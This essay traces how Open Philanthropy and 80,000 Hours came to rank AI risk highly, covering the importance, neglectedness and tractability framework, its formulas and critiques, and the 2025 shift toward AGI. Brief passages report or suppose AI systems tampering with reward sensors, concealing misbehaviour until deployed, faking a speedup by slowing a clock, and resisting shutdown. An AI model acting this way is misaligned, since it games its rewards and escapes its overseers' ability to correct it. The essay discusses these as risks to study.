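A health minister can want to reduce "global catastrophic risk", and so prevent a billion deaths, without having any opinion about the next million years. Beckstead thought it might be much easier to win broad support for preventing level 1 events, because people generally consider them more likely. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that preparations would be more politically feasible if they also helped with ordinary hurricanes and droughts. But the term is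 so loose that Shulman, interviewed for the same project, had seen people apply it to financial crises. It also doesn't settle which to prioritise when preventing the most deaths and protecting the long-term future require different projects.

### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind about the name

In its early years, Open Philanthropy called this part of its work "global catastrophic risks". It later adopted the term "Longtermism", after the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. By June 2021 it had also divided its leadership by time horizon. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky announced that Alexander Berger would become co-CEO and lead most of the work whose results people could verify within their lifetimes. Karnofsky was concentrating on the very long-run future. The organisation also renamed Berger's side from "near-termist" to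 "Global Health and Wellbeing".

Open Philanthropy had dropped the longtermist label by 29 September 2023, when *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* appeared. Its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team had become "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". In *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a question session on the EA Forum that October, a reader asked why the name had changed. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work on technical AI safety, answered that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology. Staff had picked the new name from a few candidates after a survey. Muehlhauser, by then in charge of grants on AI governance, added that the new name was really the original one.

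Open Philanthropy's glossary gives a similar reason, that these risks could threaten many people in the near future. It adds that the new name pairs better with "Global Health and Wellbeing". Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) similarly became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Cotra said that the new name did not reflect a sharp break in how the team worked, and that she expected no particular changes in strategy. People who cared only about the present could now join without feeling out of place, but the team kept priorities it had developed while many of its staff were thinking about the far future. An outsider who saw only the new name would have had more trouble guessing why the team had chosen those priorities.

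Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. A month earlier, according to its *AI Program Update* (2025), its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme had become "Navigating Transformative AI", although most of the programme's grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes. Biosecurity has its own fund, and a third fund, described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, pays for work relevant to several risks, including support for the effective altruism movement.

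Coefficient Giving still uses "global catastrophic risk" as the general term in 2026. It defines this as a risk that could cause "severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale", and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. This definition is broader than one that requires a danger to billions of people, and much broader than Bostrom's, since a collapsed economy can recover.

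## Why did AI risk score well on importance, neglectedness and tractability?

Once Open Philanthropy had decided to work on global catastrophes, it had to choose between pandemics, volcanoes, AI and the rest. It compared them on importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are already doing) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). AI risk looked extremely important and very neglected. Tractability was its weak point, and Karnofsky doubted for years that outsiders could do anything useful about the risk.

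### From a checklist to a formula

The criteria date from when Open Philanthropy was still called GiveWell Labs. Its staff thought most large foundations chose their causes "from the heart" and did careful research only after that. In *Strategic cause selection*, a post from May 2012, they guessed that the choice of cause explained most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do. They listed four signs of a good cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and business, government and local charity should be unlikely to close it. Few other strong funders should be working on the problem, but those few should be getting good results.

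By about 2013 Karnofsky had reduced the list to importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", according to the EA Forum's entry *ITN framework* (2022). Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, linked these loose criteria to explicit formulae, and 80,000 Hours published a quantitative version in 2016. Michael Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes out its definitions as three ratios:

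- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, the percentage of the problem solved cancels between importance and tractability, and the percentage increase in resources cancels between tractability and neglectedness. That leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Neglectedness matters because one dollar is a bigger percentage increase for a small field than for a large one.

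How much it matters depends on how fast returns diminish. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Let *W* be the value of solving the whole problem, *s* the share that a doubling solves, and *R* the money the field already has. An extra *x* dollars is then worth

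*W* × *s* × log₂(1 + *x*/*R*).

Suppose that two problems, A and B, would each be worth 100 if solved:

| Problem | Current funding | Share solved by a doubling | Value of the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 10% | 0.014 |
| B | $10 million | 1% | 0.14 |
| B, after its funding rises | $1 billion | 1% | 0.0014 |

At the start, the next dollar does ten times more good in B than in A, because B is ten times harder but has only a hundredth of A's funding. The two are equal when B's funding reaches $100 million, and at $1 billion the next dollar does a tenth as much good in B as in A. Reaching $100 million takes about 3.3 doublings of B's funding, which solve only 3.3 per cent of the problem. A cause can therefore be an excellent place for the next dollar even when nobody is close to solving it.

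80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where a two-point increase represents a tenfold increase in the factor, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying. It bases the importance score mainly on how a problem affects future generations. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent gets 12 points, the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, or roughly curing cancer.

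A donor who counted only people alive today would give extinction risk a lower score. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent saves 0.001 × 8 billion × 40 = 320 million years of life. A cure for cancer that helped people for 50 years would save five billion years, about sixteen times as many. The donor should therefore take between two and three points off the score for extinction. A total utilitarian who accepted Bostrom's estimates would add far more points than that. 80,000 Hours says such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and depend heavily on people's values.

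### Choosing between catastrophes

Berger (2014) applied the three criteria informally in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He thought global catastrophic risks as a group did well on importance and neglectedness but poorly on tractability, because humanity has little practice at preventing them and a donor would struggle to tell whether she had made a difference.

He ranked natural risks below man-made ones. Our species is several hundred thousand years old, and if it had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. This reasoning is a little suspect, because we could only make the calculation if humanity had survived, but the evidence on asteroids also suggested that natural risks were low. NASA had already tracked 93 per cent of those large enough to possibly cause a global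 catastrophe, and Berger put the remaining risk at about 1 in 100,000 over the next century. We have no comparably long record of surviving technologies that are a few decades old or don't exist yet.

Berger narrowed the field further by looking at how much philanthropists already spent on each risk. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk on which philanthropists spent as much as $10 million. He ranked biosecurity first, followed by research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to offset global warming). He put AI third, but wasn't sure it should rank even that high.

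Berger was doubtful mainly because most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was normally inclined to defer to them. But he had never seen a rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified this lack of concern, and he thought funding one might be worthwhile whatever it found. If Open Philanthropy took up AI, he expected it to spend less on it than on the other two priorities.

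Karnofsky added a note saying that he found AI considerably more promising. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a fairly low probability of success. A year earlier, in the list of catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy republished, he had mentioned AI only as one of several technologies, along with nuclear and biological weapons, that might make wars and accidents worse.

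By March 2015 the group had finished its comparison. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) again placed biosecurity first, partly because the same work could help against ordinary and engineered epidemics, and partly because governments already spent large sums that a philanthropist might influence. AI was in the second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work relevant to several risks. The staff now thought AI was the only risk on the list that might be more threatening than a pandemic. But the field was so small that Elon Musk's recent commitment of $10 million to research on AI risk left them unsure whether it was still neglected.

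### What the experts' silence meant

Karnofsky had believed since 2007 that powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could be one of the most important developments in history, and that it would not necessarily share human values. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he recalled that the lack of endorsements had put him off. He had reasoned that if the danger was real, there ought to be experts on it, and that since hardly any computer scientists supported MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He therefore took the cause's neglectedness as a sign that it was a bad one. By 2012 he thought the main counterargument was that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent.

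In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk from AI, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it. The colleagues seemed to have no particular reason for dismissing the risk.

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message was very close to what MIRI had been saying for years with little success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticise it harshly. The praise for the book surprised him, as did Stuart Russell's agreement that there was a real problem in giving AI the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read relied on his distinction between tools and agents.

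He had also begun to doubt that distinction. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work best, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. He had hoped that people would be able to see how an advanced AI reached its conclusions, but deep learning made that look very hard.

A conference on AI risk in January 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist, although he thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. His new explanation was that no academic field covered the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

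This was a good reason to stop dismissing the risk. It was much weaker evidence that the risk was large, because researchers who have never thought about an argument can't be expected to have refuted it. It was also barely relevant to whether anyone could reduce the risk. Karnofsky also concluded, more questionably, that he should in future give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. He acknowledged in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might have become an echo chamber that exaggerated the importance of AI.

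If the events of 2014 and 2015 had convinced him, they might also have convinced other donors, and the cause might have stopped being neglected just as he came to see its merits. Open Philanthropy spent 2015 investigating whether it was still neglected. It helped pay for the research grants that Musk was funding, and it hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, to survey the whole field.

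### The case Open Philanthropy made in 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. The organisation would spend more senior staff time on AI that year than on any other focus area, though not necessarily more money.

Karnofsky's case for importance was about "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, with only moderate confidence, but was much more confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. The technology might give a dictator or terrorist enormous power, or a badly designed system might pursue the wrong goal and cause a disaster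 by accident. He guessed that a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, because people would take precautions. Even so, he could think of nothing else as likely to change the world as much in the same period, with such a large difference between the best and worst outcomes.

Karnofsky counted possible "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the world", and he was willing to act on a low probability if the stakes were high enough. Readers who rejected either assumption would have found AI much less exceptional. Unlike Bostrom, he did not multiply the risk by trillions of future lives.

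On neglectedness, Karnofsky separated AI research in general, which was large and growing, from research on its dangers. Only a few organisations worked on the dangers, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

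Tractability had long been his "biggest reservation". Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then today's research could be useless. He changed his mind partly because he now took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within 20 years, in which case current methods were more likely to matter. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could already work on, such as how to design a system that won't tamper with its own reward. A system that learns to maximise a reward might find that it can alter the sensor that records it, and then try to stop anyone from fixing the sensor. It could behave well in every test and do this only once it had access to the outside world.

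He thought that even if none of the early research proved useful, grants could bring more technically skilled people into the field, and they would already be working in it when the danger was closer. He compared this to the slow growth of other fields that philanthropists had supported for decades.

Karnofsky's final claim about tractability was modest. He saw "a reasonable amount of potential" and thought that importance and neglectedness made up for the limited tractability. Because the three factors multiply, high scores on the other two can offset low tractability, but not zero tractability. Karnofsky recognised that it could even be negative. Publicity about the risk might provoke premature regulation, which he thought would be unhelpful or harmful at the time, or turn AI researchers against the subject.

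Karnofsky tried to find people who disagreed. Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most seemed broadly supportive, but most had also spent little time on the question. A few well-known researchers who might have been the strongest critics declined to talk. The conversations were therefore rather poor evidence that Karnofsky was right, though they were good evidence that the field wasn't hostile.

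### Problems with the method

Karnofsky's early suspicion of neglected causes is also a general objection to the framework. People may be ignoring a problem because they have good reason to think it hopeless. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes nearly two-thirds of the world's ill health but which few research institutes study, partly because many scientists think ageing is very hard to slow.

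In principle, the tractability score already covers this, because doubling the resources for a nearly impossible problem would solve almost none of it and the total score would be low. But that reasoning assumes we can estimate tractability without looking at what experts choose to work on, and in 2016 there was almost no track record of research on AI risk to look at instead. Karnofsky's attempts to find out why researchers ignored the subject were therefore more useful than any score for how much they ignored it.

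80,000 Hours also argues that people often neglect a problem because they don't care about those it affects. Someone who cares about a group ten times more than the average person should expect helping that group to do about ten times more good, by her own standards. Berger made a similar point about future generations, who can't vote or hold today's institutions to account. This helps explain why governments might underspend on preparing for a volcano that may not erupt for 10,000 years, but it explains less about the neglect of AI risk. If AI could kill everyone within 20 years, people alive today had a strong reason to pay for protection for their own sake, so they probably neglected the risk because they didn't believe in it or had never heard of it.

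The assumption of logarithmic returns is also open to doubt. Cotton-Barratt defends it for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose a solution could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion. If the cost is as likely to fall between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, then each doubling of the budget has the same chance of being the one that solves the problem.

But sometimes we do know roughly what success costs. Half the money needed for a mission to deflect an asteroid would achieve nothing, so the last dollars are worth far more than the first. The assumption of logarithmic returns also fails for a problem nobody has worked on, because it makes the value of the first dollar infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that people already spend at least $1 million on any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. According to *ITN framework*, MacAskill,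 Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work affects the value of further work and allows for returns that stay constant or increase. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for open-ended AI safety research, but a poor guess for an international AI agreement that achieves nothing until every leading country has signed it.

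Someone who scores causes by intuition can easily count the same fact twice. They might call AI risk important because nobody is dealing with it, then give it extra credit for being neglected. They might also mark down a crowded field as intractable because the easy work is finished, then mark it down again for being crowded. 80,000 Hours made this mistake less likely in February 2017, when it stopped scoring solvability by general impressions and defined it as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

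Precise definitions of the factors don't help if people define the problem differently for each factor. If importance covers every way AI could go wrong, including misuse by terrorists, then neglectedness has to count the people who work on preventing terrorism and on computer security, as well as those who study how to give AI the right goals. Companies also do some relevant work because customers want reliable products. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of neglectedness and lowers the score for solvability instead, reasoning that others have probably already tried many of the promising approaches.

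Even with consistent definitions, a cause's score depends on how broadly the cause is defined. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Someone can therefore favour a cause by defining it narrowly and the alternatives broadly. In *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016), Michael Dickens objects more generally that the three factors are only a proxy for what we care about, the effect of a particular use of time or money. A poor project in a high-scoring cause may do less good than an excellent one in a crowded field.

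The usual defence of scoring causes this way is that nobody can evaluate every project in the world, so we need some way to decide where to look. 80,000 Hours describes the framework as one tool among several. Coefficient Giving still values neglectedness, noting that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, or roughly twelve times as much per death. But it no longer requires a cause to be neglected, because it has also found valuable opportunities in crowded fields. Using the framework to decide where to look is sensible, but it means a high score can justify investigating a cause and not, by itself, funding it. Karnofsky used it this way in 2016, when he committed staff time to AI before he had found many grants to make.

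### Is AI safety still neglected?

The field has grown a great deal since then. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), an EA Forum post, estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related subjects such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimated total rose from 400 to 1,100, although some of the increase may come from more thorough counting. One reader thought the new figure was still much too low because the list left out dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add those he had missed.

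The field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, so if returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, one extra person in 2025 did about 36 per cent as much good as one in 2022. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field with 1,000 staff gets 6 points out of 12 for neglectedness, while one with 100 gets 8. If the field had kept growing at its average rate since 2022, about 40 per cent a year, it would have had roughly 1,500 people in 2026 and lost another third of a point.

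Figures for spending are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, an AI-generated reference site, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, which is only a rough guide. That amount would also earn about 6 points, but it leaves out spending by AI companies and governments, so the true total must be higher and the field less neglected. Even so, the midpoint of $120 million is less than a sixth of the $800 million a year that funders spend on tuberculosis research, and about 0.15 per cent of what they spend on cancer research.

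AI safety is therefore still a small field, but it has lost much of the advantage it had when Berger made his comparison. In 2014 he knew of no philanthropic spending on AI risk above single-digit millions of dollars a year. If the 2024 estimate is about right, funding has grown at least twelvefold, and by the formula the next dollar does at most a twelfth as much good unless importance or tractability has risen. A higher chance that transformative AI is coming soon can make up part of the difference. But someone who began with Karnofsky's 10 per cent can raise that probability at most tenfold, to certainty, so to make up the rest she would also have to think the danger greater, or the work more tractable, than he did in 2016.

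## How did 80,000 Hours come to rank AI risk first?

In its early years, 80,000 Hours put most emphasis on earning to give. Todd explains why in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its current career guide. Ord had shown him data on how much ill health different treatments prevented per dollar, and the best were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median one. Some of the figures turned out to be wrong, but the best treatments were still far more cost-effective after corrections. So anyone who donated to them could do a great deal of good, whatever job they had.

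Todd and his colleagues then asked whether some other problem might be even bigger and more neglected. In his account, they moved from global health to factory farming, then to future generations, engineered pandemics (from 2014) and finally AI (from 2016). This sequence simplifies the history, since staff had first come across the arguments about AI in 2009 and were sceptical, and Todd says they followed the subject long before they ranked it first.

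80,000 Hours thought by 2017 that AI safety was shorter of researchers than of money. Its advice for people worried about AI listed five options, with earning to give last, as a reasonable choice for anyone who didn't suit the other four.

### The scores of 2016 and 2017

Wiblin's framework for scoring problems came out in April 2016, according to an index on 80,000 Hours' website. That month, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced a full page on AI and put spending on the problem at "well under $10 million a year". Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority a month later.

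That year's ranking covered ten areas. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation fully recommended only three: AI risk, promoting effective altruism, and research into which problems to prioritise. It ranked AI risk first and rated it over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. Readers could take a quiz to see how their own assumptions changed the order.

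Wiblin (2017), in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, gave AI these scores under a revised version of the framework:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% |
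| Total | 27 out of 36 | |

The problem with the highest total ranks first. Two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem with a total of 25 would be a tenth as promising as AI, and one with 23 would be a hundredth as promising.

80,000 Hours also published a table for converting total scores back into results. A score of 27 implies that one extra person working on AI safety lowers existential risk by about three in a million, equivalent to saving about 24,000 of the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017. That seems implausibly high for an average recruit, and 80,000 Hours advised against relying on these conversions. It also didn't believe that problems really differed by factors of thousands. Staff were fairly confident that one problem was better to work on than another when the gap was at least four points, and treated a gap of three points or fewer as a close call.

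### How much depended on the scale score

Wiblin's figure of 1–10 per cent was for a "serious catastrophe". In the scale table, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction scores 14 points and removing a 10 per cent risk scores 16. His 15 points are therefore right only if nearly every serious catastrophe would end humanity or do comparable damage to its future. If only one in ten would, the score for extinction risk drops to 13.

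The weight given to future people matters more. Extinction risk scores two to three points lower for someone who counts only people alive today, as the comparison with curing cancer showed, and this lowers AI's total to between 24 and 25.

In 2016, health in developing countries scored a little over six points below AI. If the gap was the same in 2017, a reader who gave no weight to future generations would have put AI only three or four points ahead, on the edge of what 80,000 Hours called a close call. If she also thought the risk was a tenth of Wiblin's estimate, the lead would have shrunk to one or two points. AI could still have come first, but she would have had little reason to leave a good career in global health for it.

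People who shared the concern for humanity's future could still disagree about how to rank the risks. After looking at the scored list in *Best problems to work on?*, Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute, gave his own ranking of existential risks for humanity as a whole. He put nuclear war first, because it seemed the largest risk at that moment, then biotechnology, then AI. He thought AI might still come first for groups like his own, which could do something about its neglect.

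In a 2020 student critique, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff attacked the solvability score. She argued that if doubling the effort removes only 1 per cent of the risk, the effect is negligible and AI should lose its place as a primary cause. This doesn't follow, because removing 1 per cent of an enormous expected loss can be well worth $10 million a year. She argued more convincingly that people who study a hypothetical catastrophe can only guess the numbers. Each score in Wiblin's table could easily have been off by two points, and each such error would change AI's total by a factor of ten.

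### Three versions of the AI problem

Benjamin Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, replaced Wiblin's page with a much longer one in August 2022. He said that it mainly gave his own views, though the website's director and the chief executive broadly agreed with its conclusions. The estimates changed a good deal between the two pages, and have changed again in Todd's current guide:

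| | Wiblin, 2017 | Hilton, 2022 | Todd, current guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 1–10% for a serious catastrophe within 100 years | About 10% for an existential catastrophe within 100 years | Above 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
| People working on it | Fewer than 100 | About 300 | About 1,000 on alignment and control |
| Yearly spending | $9 million | $50 million (in 2020) | $1 billion on alignment and control |

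80,000 Hours no longer prints scores on its list, but we can estimate them. Hilton's 10 per cent risk would give AI 16 points for scale, one more than in 2017, and spending of $50 million a year would give it 6.6 for neglectedness, 1.4 fewer. If solvability stayed at 4, the total would be 26.6, almost the same as in 2017. Using Todd's $1 billion instead would lower neglectedness to 4 and the total to about 24.

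So by the old method, an extra person now does perhaps a thirtieth as much good as one did in 2017, unless the work has become easier. Todd thinks work on AI risk is plausibly about 100 times more impactful than work on the best global health programmes, down from over 1,000 times in 80,000 Hours' 2016 ranking. But the old method has no separate term for urgency, which is now the reason staff give most often.

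The explanation of how AI might cause a disaster has changed too. Wiblin worried mainly about machines that follow a badly chosen instruction exactly. In his example, a drug company's system is told to reduce the incidence of cancer. It designs a drug that prevents cancer but contains a hidden poison, which years later kills everyone who took the drug, before they can develop the disease.

Todd starts with how companies train modern AI. Developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They can only reward behaviour that looks good to them, and the system may learn something different from what they wanted. For example, when an OpenAI model was asked to make a program run faster, it slowed down the computer's clock so that the program seemed to run a thousand times faster. Todd shares Bostrom's fear that a more capable system would gather resources and resist being switched off,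 and thinks it might hide this until its developers could no longer stop it. He also worries that, even if training works as intended, people might use an obedient AI to seize power.

Wiblin wrote about the fate of humanity but hardly mentioned future generations, although his 15 points for scale depended heavily on them. Hilton's main estimate was for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent damage to the future. 80,000 Hours still gives concern for future generations as one reason for the order of its current list. But it now adds that AI and biological risks would plausibly stay on top for someone who cared only about people alive today, if that person thought AGI would transform the world and might arrive as soon as 2030.

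### From a ranking to a job

The framework includes a score for personal fit, from 0 for someone with no motivation or relevant skills to 4 for a potential world leader in the field. The scale is logarithmic, so those four points represent a hundredfold difference. An outstanding virologist with no aptitude for AI research should therefore stay in biosecurity unless AI leads by more than four points on the other factors. Fit matters much less for donors, since anyone's money is equally useful.

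The advice changes again for people who coordinate. Suppose there is one vacancy in AI safety and one in biosecurity. Maya would do 10 units of good in the AI job or 8 in the biosecurity job, and Tom would do 9 in AI or 2 in biosecurity. Maya is the better candidate for both jobs, but together they do 17 units of good if she takes the biosecurity job and Tom takes the AI job, and 12 if they swap. Because of comparative advantage, even someone who agrees that AI comes first may have good reason to work on something else. 80,000 Hours says it wants a majority of its readers, but not all, to aim for a problem near the top of its list.

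The organisation puts this into practice through one-to-one advice, introductions and a job board. Neel Nanda was studying mathematics and doubted longtermism when 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him find internships. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads its interpretability team, which studies how AI systems work internally. He decided AGI was a real danger to people alive today, so he didn't need to accept the argument about the far future to work on AI safety.

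Nanda's story is more informative than most of the organisation's figures because it includes what he did after he changed his plans. In its review of 2016, 80,000 Hours (2016) counted nine people who had made "significant plan changes" and taken jobs in effective altruist organisations or priorities research that they probably wouldn't have had otherwise. It also took credit for one person's move to a leading AI company. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* claimed to have helped over 1,000 people shift their careers towards AI risk.

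These numbers show that many people found the organisation useful, but not how many would have ended up in the same jobs anyway. That is especially hard to judge because people who ask for advice about AI safety are usually interested in it already. A person may also be grateful for a conversation that changed nothing, or announce a plan and drop it a year later. "Helped" could mean anything from a single phone call to finding someone a job. The total would be close to the 1,100 people in an outside estimate of the whole field for 2025, so either 80,000 Hours had a part in a very large share of AI safety careers, or it is counting more loosely than the estimate did. To measure its effect properly, it would have to spend several years comparing people it advised with similar applicants it didn't. Even that comparison would only count jobs, not measure whether the work in them made AI safer.

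### The shift of 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Eight years earlier, Wiblin's page had used Niel Bowerman as an example. Bowerman had planned to work on climate policy, but he read the arguments about AI and joined Bostrom's institute instead.

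AI had been at the top of the list since 2016 and stayed there, but 80,000 Hours cut back its work on everything else. It kept its old articles online but planned to write almost nothing new on problems unrelated to AGI, and it became more selective about listing other jobs on its board. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its staff, expected about 80 per cent of podcast episodes over the next two years to be about AI.

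Staff gave three main reasons in 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). They thought AGI might arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years before. They also thought there was still time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and habits, and that the organisation was well placed to help people who wanted to do so. They called the decision a bet and accepted that it would leave other causes more neglected.

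In June they revised the list to match. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that they added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and moved nuclear weapons into a broader entry on great power conflict. They also removed building effective altruism and priorities research from the ranking, because such work is a way of tackling other problems and is hard to compare with them. The staff said they still valued both areas, which in 2016 had been the only ones besides AI that the organisation fully recommended. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduced a list headed by power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power, and engineered pandemics.

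80,000 Hours has since pushed back the AGI forecast behind its shift. After January 2026 it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" in its announcement. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50 per cent chance. A delay of a few years hardly weakens the case for preparing, but it makes a 2025 proposal by a forum user called untanglerfish look sensible. The user had asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to a broader focus if, for example, AI systems failed a specified test by 2030. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours promises to look for signs that the strategy is failing, but it doesn't specify a test, date or level of investment that would count as one.

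All twelve issues of the 80,000 Hours newsletter from 24 September to 30 November 2026 were about AI. The last, *It's still up to us in 2027*, had the subtitle "Spend 2027 working on AI safety" (80,000 Hours, 2026).

### Who decides, and who can follow the advice?

A newcomer wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might well be justified, but was uneasy that such an important introduction to effective altruism had made it with so little openness or input from others. Jess Binksmith replied for the staff that the general career advice was still useful whatever cause readers chose, and that an explicit focus on AGI would make the organisation's views clearer. The second point is fair, since readers can more easily discount advice when they know what the adviser believes. But knowing this doesn't help someone who needs up-to-date advice about malaria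 or nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours admits that it no longer actively investigates such problems and that its views on them will become dated, and it sends readers with other interests to groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

The choice of advisers is a more serious problem. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes a description in which the organisation regularly surveys experts and general advisers "who share our values". For some important questions, including the list of problems, one staff member gathers opinions and settles the official position. It makes sense to set aside people with different values, because somebody who cares only about his own country will rank problems differently without knowing anything new about AI. But people who share values often read the same authors and work for the same funders, so they can also share mistakes.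 The named interviewees for the 2017 page included Bostrom, as well as the head of MIRI, a major donor to AI safety, and Daniel Dewey, whose job was to find people in the field to fund. Wiblin summarised several critics fairly, including the economist Robin Hanson, but didn't list them among the people he spoke to.

Many readers also find that they can't do what the list recommends. Wiblin suggested technical research for people who could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similar subject. He pointed out that about half the staff of a research organisation do other work, such as management, accounting or events, but a field of fewer than 100 people had few such jobs. The complaint came up again when 80,000 Hours started a video channel. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* thought that stories about AI killing everyone by 2027 alarmed viewers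 without giving them practical steps. In November 2026 the newsletter listed seven projects that it said millions of people could help with.

The advice to work for AI companies is harder to defend. In 2017, Wiblin listed ten groups of organisations as good places to work, with Google DeepMind first and OpenAI third. By July 2024, forum users were discussing a post called *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Another commenter on the video channel argued that these companies want to build AGI before their competitors, so they will eventually expect even safety staff to help. Someone like Nanda can reply that researchers learn most about powerful systems where companies build them. Both arguments may be right, and which matters more probably depends on the job and on whether the employee can refuse to help build AGI.

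80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at AI companies. In its 2025 strategy, it describes them as jobs in which a person can easily do a lot of accidental harm. In an October 2026 newsletter addressed to the companies' staff, Wiblin urged them to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay the start of AI self-improvement or make it less dangerous, and to change projects immediately if it wasn't.

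## What does "longtermism" claim, and why was the word introduced?

In 2017, people who worked on AI risk or pandemics for the sake of future generations had no good name for what they believed. They usually called themselves "people interested in x-risk (existential risk) reduction". Ord was writing a book on the subject, which made the problem more urgent, so he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began leading discussions about a better term. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

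MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, objected that the old phrase was clumsy jargon, that it named a bad thing to reduce when the aim was a good future, and that people tended to think it referred only to extinction.

His other, more important objections were that the phrase picked out the wrong people. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century might work to prevent it purely for the sake of people alive today. Someone who cares about the far future might prefer to improve people's values, or the design of a future world government before it becomes permanent. The economist Tyler Cowen cares about the long run and thinks faster economic growth is one of the best ways to improve it. MacAskill wanted a word that covered all these strategies for improving the long run, much as "environmentalism" covers people who disagree about nuclear power.

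### From the strong claim to the weak one

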